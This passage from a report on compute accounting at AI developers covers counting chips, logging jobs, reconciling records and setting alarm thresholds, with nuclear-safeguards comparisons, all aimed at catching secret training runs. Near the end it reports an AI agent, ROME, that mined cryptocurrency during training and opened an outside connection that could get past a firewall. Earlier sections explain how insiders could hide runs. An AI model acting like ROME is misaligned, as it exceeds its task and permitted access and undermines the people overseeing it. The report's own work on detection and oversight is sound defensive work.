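| Owned chips | 50,000 | 90 days | 108.0 million |
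| Leased chips at partners' sites | 100,000 | 90 days | 216.0 million |
| Reserved at cloud A | 200,000 | 90 days | 432.0 million |
| Reserved at cloud B | 130,000 | 90 days | 280.8 million |
| On demand, various providers | 5,000 on average | 90 days | 10.8 million |
| New racks | 45,000 | last 30 days | 32.4 million |
| Total | 500,000 on average | | 1,080.0 million |

An accountant who counted chips only on the last day would find 530,000 and overstate the quarter's capacity by 65 million chip-hours, nearly as many as a 10²⁶ FLOP run requires. Counting only on the first day would understate capacity by 32 million chip-hours. This error is more dangerous because it could conceal a job.

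Reserved chips, which a customer typically books for days or months, count toward the total even when idle, since an insider could use that idle time. On-demand chips, which providers bill for in units ranging from seconds to hours, count only while the developer has them.

Borrowed chips are harder to count because the provider may never send a bill. For example, it might lend a customer a cluster to try out new hardware. The provider's record of which nodes it assigned to which account would still show the loan, so the auditor should ask for that record along with the invoices. When a developer lends chips out, it should subtract them from its total only when the borrower has confirmed the dates. Otherwise, an insider could use chips that were supposedly on loan.

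*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which sets out the VCAD proposal in detail, classes racks that have not yet come into use as idle compute, so they are part of capacity and someone has to account for them. The table counts new racks from the day they have power. If the illustrative developer counted them only from their first scheduled job, say 10 days later, the accounts would omit 10.8 million chip-hours, more than the 7 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Racks still in their crates do not need to be counted yet, provided that someone verifies that they have not been unpacked.

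### Converting different chips into one unit

Providers bill for the chips they have, so someone has to convert hours on a TPU or a Trainium chip into H100-hours. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record each job's chip type, convert the hours to a common unit and publish the ratios they used.

The right ratio depends on the job. Training speed depends heavily on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The ratio also depends on software, because a chip can perform well below its specifications on code written for a different chip. Suppose the capacity at cloud A in the table consists of 250,000 chips of the provider's own design, here called chip X, and the rest of the fleet is H100s.

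| Basis of the ratio (illustrative) | One chip X in H100s | All 250,000 in H100s | Example developer's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on the developer's own training code | 0.6 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 0.8 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Memory speed | 1.0 | 250,000 | 550,000 |

All three ratios are defensible, yet the highest and lowest totals differ by 100,000 chips, or 216 million chip-hours over the 90 days. That is three times the chip-hours needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

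The accountant can avoid most of the problem by balancing the accounts for each type of chip in that chip's own hours and converting only what is left over to H100-hours. If 10 million hours on chip X are unexplained, they equal between 6 and 10 million H100-hours, a range narrow enough to judge how serious the gap is.

The conversion ratio can hide a secret run if someone uses one figure for capacity and another for jobs. At the illustrative developer, chip X provides 540 million hours in the quarter, of which honest logs might cover 470 million. At a ratio of 0.8, that is 376 million H100-hours of declared work. Suppose an insider takes 88 million of the logged hours for a secret 10²⁶ FLOP run, leaving 382 million in the logs, and arranges for the logged jobs to be converted at 1.0 while capacity stays at 0.8. Declared work is then 382 million H100-hours, slightly more than before, so the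 converted accounts don't reveal the secret run. The 88 million hours would still be missing from accounts kept in chip X's own hours. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, would also let a reader check that capacity and jobs were converted at the same one.

### Compute bought through other companies

Dean and Larsen give seven ways to defeat their scheme, and "external compute" is among those that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Once a company has to report a number, its staff have a reason to improve it. A research team that has used up its share of the company's chips might pay for access to a rival's model, and the work would never appear in the accounts.

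Lifland mentions two possibilities. A company could do its own AI research with other companies' models. It would then have no chips to count for that work, because the rival charges for the text its model processes and doesn't share its record of chip-hours. The developer could also use its own public model for the research, as if for a customer, and someone could then bring the results back inside. The total would include those chips and the logs would include the job, but it would be logged as customer use.

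An insider who wants a private model would more likely go through a contractor or a friendly company that rents chips in its own name. Payments are then the best lead. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, which would be hard to get past a finance department without an explanation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $14 million, which a chief executive might well be able to approve as a data contract. The auditor can search for payments to cloud companies, model providers and data suppliers, and ask what compute each payment bought.

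Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they are not using external compute in this way. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for instance as part of the company's financial reports. An executive who concealed an outside cluster would then be responsible for a false statement, and the colleagues who prepared the report would have good reason to ask about external compute beforehand.

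None of this would work if an outside backer paid for the insider's chips. The developer's books would contain no payment for them, and its suppliers would have no account for them in its name. The cloud company renting out the chips might learn who was behind the account if it checked its customers' identities thoroughly. Otherwise, the best chance to catch the insider would be when they copied the code or the model out of the developer's systems.

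## Logging workloads: what each record must say and in how much detail

The accountants need a count of the chips and a record of every job that used them. The VCAD proposal suggests fields for these records. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### The four types of record in VCAD

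Dean and Larsen want each developer to keep a database covering all the compute it uses. Every entry would list the chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields would depend on whether the job was research and development (R&D), external inference for customers, internal inference for the developer's own purposes, or monitoring, in which a model checks other workloads for misuse.

| Field | R&D | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
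|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | API key or login | API key | Owner |
| Model | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | – | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Does it feed into training? | – | Yes or no | Yes or no | – |
| Links to other records | Jobs and agents it started; agent that started it | – | AI R&D jobs it launched | Workloads it monitored |

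An API key is a code that identifies who is calling a model, and a transcript is the model's input and output text. The exceptions are for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store a user's text.

In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one R&D entry lists the user "mchen", 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, the script train.py and the dataset web-mix-v9. A customer's entry and a monitoring entry both list 41 million tokens, presumably because the monitor read all of that customer's traffic. An auditor could use such matches to check that the monitoring happened.

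The mchen entry would be of limited use in finding a secret model. It shows that a staff member ran a large job on what looks like web data. But R&D entries have no field for the model, so a reader couldn't tell whether the result became the company's next product or was kept in a private folder.

Zero data retention is more worrying inside a company than outside it. Customers have ordinary reasons to want it, such as protecting medical or legal files. But Dean and Larsen's table also applies the exception to internal inference, so a chief executive could request it to use an unreleased model without leaving a transcript. The entry would still show the key, the model and the number of tokens. A developer that wants to check its own leaders could refuse the exception for internal use or require a second person's approval.

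### Sorting the records

After logging the jobs, the developer converts the chip-hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and estimates how much compute was idle. The sorting separates "capabilities" work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any work that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training better models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

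They illustrate the result with an invented allocation. The right-hand column below applies their shares to the illustrative developer's capacity.

| Category | Share in Dean and Larsen's example | Chip-hours at the example developer, 90 days (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 691 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 205 million |
| Idle | 7% | 76 million |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitoring for misuse) | 4% | 43 million |
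| Other R&D | 4% | 43 million |
| Work for customers that the developer trains on | 2% | 22 million |

The last row covers customers' model usage that the developer feeds back into training, directly or after paraphrasing it. Dean and Larsen describe it as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate from the 19%. Adding it to capabilities R&D brings capabilities work to 66%. The table has no row for an unexplained remainder, although Dean and Larsen would have the developer publish any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve.

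Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measurement in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, as the twelfth of their 14 metrics, and rate its feasibility as moderate to high. They believe that developers already track compute closely and that the hard part is sorting it. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but a company that spends billions of dollars on chips probably knows which teams are using them.

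Classifying compute is harder than counting it. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating the attempts is inference and learning from them is training. VCAD classifies the attempts as internal inference, while Chan and colleagues would probably count them as post-training. For the illustrative reinforcement learning job of 28 million chip-hours, this choice could move up to 2.6% of capacity between categories. VCAD also classifies evaluations as internal inference, but Chan and colleagues give them their own category.

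Chan and colleagues warn that if companies work differently, their figures may not be comparable. They suggest sorting jobs with two classifiers, one that tags everything submitted to a cluster and another that tags the logs of internal agents and chats.

### Why the capabilities split does not expose an insider

VCAD is meant to slow AI progress, and Lifland's example is a rule limiting AI R&D to 10% of a company's compute. Under such a rule, the concern is that a company will disguise capabilities research as something else, such as safety work. An insider who secretly trains a model doesn't need that disguise, because they can accurately label the run as capabilities R&D.

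At the illustrative developer, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours, about a tenth of the total for capabilities R&D. If the run displaces other research, the 64% figure doesn't change. The developer could then publish an accurate allocation while one of its executives trained a private model.

The rules for borderline cases make this worse. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit. This is sensible for slowing AI progress, but it puts doubtful jobs into the largest category, where an insider's run is already hard to see. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible, but fine-tuning a model to give it a secret loyalty might take 84 chip-hours and could matter more than anything else the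 company did that quarter.

Dean and Larsen's published spot checks would also cover the wrong projects for detecting an insider, since they would describe a random sample of those labelled as non-capabilities. Their example also splits internal inference between the two kinds of R&D, so a reader couldn't see a rise in the company's use of its own unreleased models. Chan and colleagues keep internal inference separate because they want to know how far AI has taken over research. That separation would also make their categories more suitable for an insider check.

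Dean and Larsen list deception by executives, and internal conspiracies unknown to the leadership, among the risks that would remain. They expect that chief executives and boards would do a lot of their own checking to avoid publishing something false. These checks should help against a rogue employee, but much less against a chief executive who already knows the truth.

### Approver, project, model version and recipients

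A developer can make the same log much more useful for finding insiders by adding four fields. Suppose the illustrative developer's records for one quarter include two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Field (illustrative) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | R&D | R&D |
| Owner | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
| Chips and time | 3,250 H100s for 90 days | 3,250 H100s for 90 days |
| Code and data | Standard training code, web text | Standard training code, web text |
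| Category | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Approver | Research committee | Chief executive |
| Project | Next public model | "Special projects" |
| Model version produced | On the list of tested models | Not on the list |
| Who received the outputs | Shared model store | Folder with two readers |

VCAD would record the first five rows, which give an auditor no reason to prefer one run to the other. An auditor can tell from the last four which run to ask about, but they don't prove that Run B is illegitimate, since the chief executive may have a good reason for keeping a project small.

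The approver should be someone other than the owner, and the entry should cite a dated approval that the auditor can look up in a register. The project field links related jobs. If Run B stopped and restarted 200 times and had no project number, it would look like 200 separate experiments of 35,000 chip-hours each.

A name doesn't identify a model version precisely enough, because staff can change a model without renaming it. The log can instead use a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. The record for each training job would include the hash of the starting model and of every model saved, and the record for each inference job would include the hash of the model it ran. The log would then reveal a model that was in use but had no training record, even if training it had taken only 84 chip-hours. This is one of the few ways the log can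 reveal something that the compute totals can't. Staff would also have to log each compression or conversion of a model, since that changes the hash too, and the log can't reveal a model that runs only on machines it doesn't cover.

For a training run, the recipients are the people who can open the folder containing the finished model. For inference, they are whoever uses the API key. A whole team may share one key, so each person and each agent needs a separate one. Even then, the field shows only who received the outputs first, because someone with proper access can still copy a file or relay an answer to others.

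The developer should fill in as many fields as possible automatically. The scheduler already has the account, the chips and the times, and software can record which code a job ran and which files it opened or saved. People have to supply the project and the purpose, so an insider is most likely to lie in those fields. If the scheduler rejects jobs without a valid project number, the insider has to use a real project's number, and the people running that project may notice.

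The scheduler should also create the record when a job starts. If it did so only at the end, a secret training run wouldn't appear in the log until the model was finished.

### Jobs that AI agents start

It is clear who is responsible for a job when an engineer submits it by hand, but less clear when an AI agent does. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a data filter. The agent starts 40 experiments, and one of these starts a second agent, which launches a training run. If the run's owner field names the second agent, the record shows no person responsible for it. If the field names the engineer, whose permissions both agents are using, it names someone who may not know about the run.

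VCAD's links between records are meant for such cases. An R&D entry lists the agent that started the job and any jobs and agents that the job started. An entry for internal inference lists the AI R&D jobs that the inference launched. An investigator can follow these links from the training run back to the engineer's request and read in the transcript what the engineer asked for. The transcript also helps when an executive blames an agent for a job that the executive ordered.

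Because the links run in both directions, they can be used to check the log. If a training run's entry lists an agent as its source but the agent's entry doesn't list the run, either the logging failed or someone changed one of the records. Dean and Larsen don't include a field for the person at the start of the chain, and an API key alone may not identify that person. The developer should add the person's name to the record of every job in the chain, so that nobody has to trace it through links that may be broken.

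With that name in each record, the accountants can add up the compute used by all the jobs that came from a single request. An agent might launch 500 jobs of 14,000 chip-hours each, none of them large enough to attract attention. Together they use 7 million chip-hours, as much as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The auditor also needs to know what the agents were allowed to do. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take, such as starting training runs, and how much human review each one needs. They caution that practice may differ from the list, because exceptions can be easy to get and human approval can be perfunctory. As a separate metric, they suggest surveying staff about AI's part in major decisions, perhaps as part of the sign-off for a training run. They would ask, among other things, whether people adopted an AI system's recommendation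 without significant changes. If so, the AI system made most of the decision, even though the approver field contains a person's name.

Links are useful only for jobs that the developer can see. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that some cloud jobs at one developer could run outside the developer's monitoring of AI agents, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

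### Monthly totals, weekly projects or hourly jobs

A developer could keep monthly totals for the whole company, weekly totals for each project, or hourly records of single jobs. The table compares these for the illustrative developer, assuming that it has 300 projects and runs 20,000 jobs a day, each lasting four hours on average. (It leaves out customers' requests, which are so numerous that the developer would have to group them by API key.)

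| Example developer, 90 days (illustrative) | Company totals by month | Project totals by week | Single jobs by hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 18 | About 3,900 | 7.2 million |
| What they can reveal | A large unexplained remainder | A project using much more than expected | Who ran a job, with what code, and what model came out |
| Cost | Little beyond existing billing records | Project numbers, and staff to maintain them | Logging on every cluster, and sorting 1.8 million jobs |
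| Trade secrets exposed | Capacity and broad strategy | Which research is growing | Code, datasets and failed experiments |
| Staff privacy | Hardly affected | Small projects identify individuals | Working hours, individual output, perhaps private chats |

An unlogged, secret 10²⁶ FLOP run on 50,000 chips would increase the illustrative developer's monthly remainder by 10% of capacity, which is hard to overlook. But if someone logged the run as research, the monthly totals might not change.

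Even monthly totals are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate compute allocations as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them, and note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Companies also withhold much coarser figures. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out that Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

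In weekly project totals, the same secret run would appear as 8.4 million chip-hours, 30 times the average project's use. If the insider charged it to another team's project, that project's leader would see a large amount of compute that the team hadn't used. This may be the best reason to keep project totals, because a team leader can spot the discrepancy without training in auditing. The main drawback is the administrative work of opening and closing project numbers and moving jobs that staff have charged to the wrong one. A rival who saw the totals would also learn a great deal from one project growing from 1% of capacity to 15%.

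Only the records of single jobs contain the fields that distinguish Run A from Run B. At two kilobytes each, 7.2 million hourly records would take up only about 14 gigabytes, though transcripts would need far more space. But reviewing all 1.8 million jobs by hand, at five minutes each, would take 150,000 hours. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, so that people review only the largest jobs, those with missing fields and a random sample of the rest.

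Staff have good reasons to dislike records this detailed. Chan and colleagues mention compute budgets as a possible measure of a researcher's performance, so employees might reasonably fear that managers would use the log to rank them. Transcripts of internal chats may include questions about someone's health or a dispute with a manager. If the suspect is the chief executive, they could also search the log to find out which employee had been testing a suspicious model.

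The developer should still record single jobs, because the accountants can add up hourly records but can't split a monthly total. It can protect its staff by restricting who sees the records. Project leaders need only their own weekly totals, and most auditors can work with codes in place of names. The person who holds the list matching codes to names should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss without the board's agreement. Lifland considers public disclosure less essential than verification, and an internal check on insiders doesn't require the company to publish anything.

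## Matching the records to approved projects

A developer that has counted its chips and logged its jobs can compare both records with a register of the projects it approved. This comparison, made for a set period, is called reconciliation. The register must be stored outside the scheduler and list each project's owner, its budget in chip-hours, its start and end dates, and the models it may train. The accountants then work through seven steps.

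1. Close the period. Fix the start and end times, and copy the logs, the register and the invoices to storage that nobody can edit. If a job is still running at the end, count its hours up to that moment and carry the rest forward.
2. Add up the capacity at each site from the inventory and the suppliers' invoices.
3. Add up the chip-hours in the scheduler's logs.
4. Match each job to an approval that was already in force when the job started, then compare each project's total with its budget.
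5. Subtract logged jobs and estimated idle time from each site's capacity to get the unexplained remainder.
6. Rank the exceptions. Size alone is a poor guide, because a small job that produced an unlisted model is more worrying than a large overspend that everyone on the team knows about.
7. Investigate each exception, and record its cause, the evidence for that cause and the name of the person who closed the case.

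### A worked ledger

The illustrative developer had 1,080 million chip-hours of capacity in the quarter, of which 30 million were unexplained. The first table breaks these figures down by site.

| Example developer, 90 days (illustrative), million chip-hours | Capacity | Logged jobs | Idle, estimated | Remainder | Remainder as share of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 108.0 | 96.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.9% |
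| Leased chips at partners' sites | 216.0 | 171.5 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 10.6% |
| Cloud A | 432.0 | 386.1 | 43.0 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Cloud B | 280.8 | 250.3 | 28.0 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| On demand | 10.8 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| New racks | 32.4 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Total | 1,080.0 | 940.0 | 110.0 | 30.0 | 2.8% |

Most of the remainder is at the leased sites. The accountants compare the partners' invoices with the scheduler's list of nodes and find 1,250 eight-chip nodes that the developer pays for but that have never run a scheduled job. Over 90 days, those 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A technician may have forgotten to connect them, or someone may have been using them without the scheduler. The accountants can't tell which from the ledger, so they next need to find out whether the nodes were drawing power.

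The second table divides the 940 million logged chip-hours by project.

| Example developer, 90 days (illustrative), million chip-hours | Approved budget | Logged jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 210 | 205 | −5 |
| Next public model | 260 | 254 | −6 |
| Coding agents | 60 | 88 | +28 |
| 298 other projects | 400 | 386 | −14 |
| No valid approval | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Total | 930 | 940 | +10 |

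The job with no valid approval used 3,250 chips for the whole quarter. Its owner had entered the number of a project that closed the previous quarter, and the scheduler accepted it. The job used 0.65% of capacity, too little to notice in the company's totals, and it adds nothing to the remainder because it is in the log. Comparing the log with the register finds it, and would find a job of 84 chip-hours just as easily, because the comparison only checks whether each job has a valid approval. Measurement error limits what the remainder can reveal but doesn't affect this check.

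The coding project passes that check because its approval is valid. The extra 28 million chip-hours, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, show up only in the comparison with its budget. Most likely, the work was harder than the team expected. To rule out an undisclosed workload, an investigator can sort the project's jobs by the person who started them and look for a model that the team had no reason to make for the project.

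The accountants shouldn't offset one project's excess use against another's unused hours. In total, the developer used only 10 million chip-hours more than it had approved, about 1%, but this figure leaves out most of the excess because other projects used less than their approved amounts.

Projects that stayed within budget left 25 million approved chip-hours unused, and an insider could record a secret job under one of these projects without creating an exception in either table. Budgets should therefore lapse at the end of the period, and the register should list the models each project may train, so that an unlisted model counts as an exception even when the project has chip-hours left.

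### Why three different people are needed

Each exception in the ledger could be hidden by someone who held two of the three jobs of approving work, running it and reconciling the accounts. Someone who both approved and ran work could add a backdated approval to the register for the unapproved run. Someone who ran the clusters and reconciled the accounts could record the 1,250 missing nodes as under repair. Someone who approved work and reconciled the accounts could raise the coding project's budget from 60 to 88 million after the quarter had ended.

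With the duties separated, an insider who wants to hide a workload needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague who will later compare records. The separation has to apply to access as well as job titles, because it exists only on paper if the head of infrastructure has a password that opens the register. A senior executive who approves projects should also need someone else's signature for their own projects.

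A developer might use separate AI agents to screen requests for compute, run the jobs and do the accounts. If all three are copies of the same model, a secret loyalty in that model would affect every step, so a person or an unrelated system should handle at least one of these duties.

### When a remainder is large enough to investigate

The remainder is never exactly zero, so the accountants need a rule for when to raise an alarm. Nuclear inspectors have a well-developed one. At plants that process uranium or plutonium, they compute what they call "material unaccounted for". Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, a paper by staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), give the formula:

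material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements of powders and liquids are imprecise, so even an honest plant gets a figure above or below zero. Inspectors compare the figure with its standard error, the typical size of the combined measurement error. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes four quantities that the agency's advisers said had to be defined: the amount that matters, how quickly inspectors must detect its loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. The detection target suggested for the illustrative developer includes the first three. It also needs the fourth, because inspectors would soon ignore an alarm that went off every week, even if it caught every violation.

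The false-alarm rate determines how large a hidden job must be before accountants can reliably detect it. Suppose errors follow a bell curve. At an honest developer, the remainder will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level has a 5% false-alarm rate. If someone hides a job of that size, the remainder is equally likely to fall above or below the alarm level, so the accountants catch the job only half the time. For them to catch it 95% of the time, the job must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in total.

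With a standard error of 1% of capacity, or 10.8 million chip-hours, compute accounting can therefore detect a hidden use of about 36 million chip-hours at the illustrative developer. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A higher alarm threshold would produce fewer false alarms but allow larger jobs to go undetected.

| Alarm level at the example developer (illustrative, standard error 1%) | Chip-hours that trigger it | False alarms per check | Use detected 95% of the time | Equivalent training run |
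|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 standard errors | 18 million | 5% | 36 million | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 standard errors | 22 million | 2.3% | 39 million | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 standard errors | 32 million | 0.13% | 50 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The ledger's remainder of 30 million chip-hours would trigger the first two alarms but not the third, which is set at the level Burr and colleagues use for their tests. If the standard error were 2% of capacity, closer to the error assumed earlier for idle time, even the most sensitive alarm would require a remainder of 36 million chip-hours, so the company-wide account would miss the 10,000 unlogged chips. The account for the leased sites would still detect them, because 2% of those sites' capacity is 4.3 million chip-hours and their remainder is more than five times that.

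The false alarm rate a developer can tolerate depends on how often it checks. With six sites and quarterly accounts, a 5% rate produces about one false alarm a year. With weekly accounts it produces about 16, so a threshold of three standard errors makes more sense, since it would produce a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that the nuclear standards of 90–95% detection and 5% false alarms, which date from the 1970s, are too lax. He thinks people would accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as they do at airports. His argument is stronger for a company's internal accounts, because a false alarm there takes some staff time, whereas a false alarm from the IAEA would suggest that a government had diverted plutonium.

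Nuclear accountancy also gives some idea of how far this method can fall short. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate that a large Japanese reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, would have to lose 246 kilograms of plutonium before inspectors could be confident that the loss was real. The estimate assumes a measurement error of 1% and an annual stocktaking. That loss is about 31 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, the amount whose loss it aims to detect. By the same measure, the illustrative developer's accounts are about 50 times too coarse to detect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

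Inspectors also remeasure individual items, and accountants can similarly open individual jobs. Doing so might reveal a secret job with a valid approval, which no comparison of totals would. In Burr and colleagues' calculation, the chance that inspectors miss a falsified item depends on whether the sample includes one and whether the inspectors recognise it if it does.

Suppose someone has disguised a secret run of 7 million chip-hours as 200 approved jobs at the illustrative developer, which runs 1.8 million jobs a quarter. A random sample of 400 jobs has only about a 4% chance of including any of the 200. If the accountants instead pick 400 chip-hours at random and open the job each belongs to, the chance rises to 95%, because larger jobs are more likely to be picked. At two hours per job, this would take fewer than two full-time reviewers. If they recognised a disguised job only half the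 time, they would need to open about 800 jobs to have a 95% chance of catching one.

### Errors that do not average out

In the simplest case, Burr and colleagues' formula for the error in an average of *n* measurements comes to:

error = √(random error² / *n* + steady error²)

Only the random part of the error shrinks as *n* grows. With the daily random error of 2% assumed earlier and a steady error of 1%, the illustrative developer's error is still 1.005% of capacity after a year. The compute that the steady error could hide keeps growing, reaching 43 million chip-hours, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a year.

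A fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had this problem. According to Lyman, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks, and by 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator's instrument for measuring the trapped powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, so even if all the missing plutonium was inside the equipment, the IAEA could not be 95% confident that nobody had taken 8 kilograms. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and took until late 1996, when the operator announced that the figure had fallen below 10 kilograms.

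In a compute ledger, a steady bias might come from a test program that runs on every chip each night without using the scheduler. The accountants should find the cause of a recurring remainder and measure it, as the Japanese operator eventually had to. If they instead treated the usual remainder as normal and looked only for increases, they could miss an insider who had been using the 10,000 unlogged chips since before the accounts began, because the remainder would already include that use.

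The accountants should be equally careful when someone explains a discrepancy by revising an estimate. In January 2003, Japan admitted that another plant at Tokai had received 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected from its records. A few months later it said the true discrepancy was 59 kilograms, because the rest had gone into waste or decayed. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured those losses so precisely. If the illustrative developer's infrastructure team raised its estimate of idle time from 110 to 135 million chip-hours to explain the missing 30 million, the remainder would fall to 5 million. The accountants should accept this only with evidence that the extra chips really were idle, such as power readings. Otherwise, they should leave the case open and set a date for the next review.

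### How compute differs from uranium

Baker and colleagues consider compute easier to account for than other AI resources, such as data and algorithms, because high-end chips are relatively specialised and take up a lot of space. However, uranium and plutonium have one advantage over compute because they can be stored, while unused chip-hours are lost.

The nuclear formula's terms for opening and closing stock don't apply, because chip-hours can't be stored. A plutonium plant that finds a discrepancy can stop work and weigh everything again, but a developer can't recount last month's chip-hours. It has to record at the time whether its chips are busy, or it may never be able to explain a discrepancy.

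Someone who steals a few grams of plutonium at a time can keep them until there is enough for a bomb. Stolen chip-hours have to be used at once, which occupies machines and may slow down other people's work. But an insider who trains a model can save it at any point and continue later, so small thefts of compute can still add up to a better model. That model may fit on a few disks and is far easier to hide than the chips that trained it.

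An insider who runs jobs only on chips that would otherwise be idle takes nothing that anyone else would have used, whereas a loss of plutonium always reduces a plant's stock. Colleagues therefore have no reason to complain, and the accounts reveal the jobs only if the estimate of idle time uses measurements rather than typical values.

### What exposed known unauthorised jobs

Several people have used their employers' or universities' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes an authorised user of two NSF-funded supercomputing centres who mined about 78 bitcoins, at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. One centre noticed odd behaviour in his account at a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. It cut the connection and investigated whether someone had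 broken into the account.

The user said the programs were part of his research. Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins* quotes a report to Congress. It adds that he claimed to be running tests, but that neither university had authorised them. The centre alerted the other NSF centres, which checked his recent activity, and one found more mining. His home institution then found that he had mined another currency on its own machines.

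Compute accounting didn't catch him. He was using resources that belonged to approved NSF projects, so his jobs might well have passed a check for a valid project number. But once the centre was suspicious, his lack of authorisation undermined his explanation, and the other institutions' records showed how far the mining had spread.

A contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, mined cryptocurrency on two of its supercomputers. He worked on data archiving and software support, so he had legitimate access to the machines. The first sign of the mining was poor performance. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO detected "a serious impairment of its infrastructure" and called the police. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports from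 the court that he ran 2,903 scripts over a little more than a month. He made A$9,422, and CSIRO put its own loss at A$76,668.

The Chinese internet company Baidu caught one of its engineers in a similar way. The engineer, who worked in operations and maintenance for its search engine, installed mining software on company servers in 2018. Reports differ on the number of servers and the dates. *Employee jailed for using Baidu servers to mine crypto* (Udemans, 2020) gives 200 servers between April and July, while *Baidu employee sentenced using server to mine bitcoin* (CnTechPost, 2020), which draws on the published court ruling, gives 155 between late January and the end of May. Baidu noticed unusual activity, which CoinDesk's *Baidu employee jailed for mining crypto on 200 company servers* describes as extra load on its systems. Like the CSIRO contractor, the engineer helped run the machines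 he misused, which is a good reason not to let such staff reconcile the compute accounts.

An AI agent has also mined cryptocurrency without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent built by a team that Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls Alibaba-affiliated. During reinforcement learning, the agent used some of the training chips to mine, which was not part of its task. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba cloud server to an outside address. This type of connection can let an outside computer get past a firewall.

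Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs. They compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

Reconciliation would probably have missed the mining, because it took place inside a training job the team had approved, on chips already assigned to that job. The researchers still needed the logs to identify which program had triggered the firewall alert.

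None of these cases tests whether accounting can find a large secret training run, because they involved so little compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the NSF user's $152,000 would pay for 76,000 chip-hours, or 0.007% of the illustrative developer's capacity. Miners also need an outside connection to collect their coins. Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* reports that in February 2018 Russian officials arrested scientists at a nuclear weapons facility who had tried to connect its supercomputer to the internet to mine cryptocurrency. An insider training a private model on the company's own data needs no such connection, so a firewall might never detect the run.

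Lyman describes a nuclear case in which accountancy did give the first warning. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the staff responsible for nuclear accounts were the first to notice, in March 2005, that too little material was arriving. By then the pipe had been leaking for eight months, and the plant took another month to confirm the leak. If a company took that long to notice a secret training run, the run would probably already be finished.

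## Allowing for idle chips, failed runs and shared research capacity

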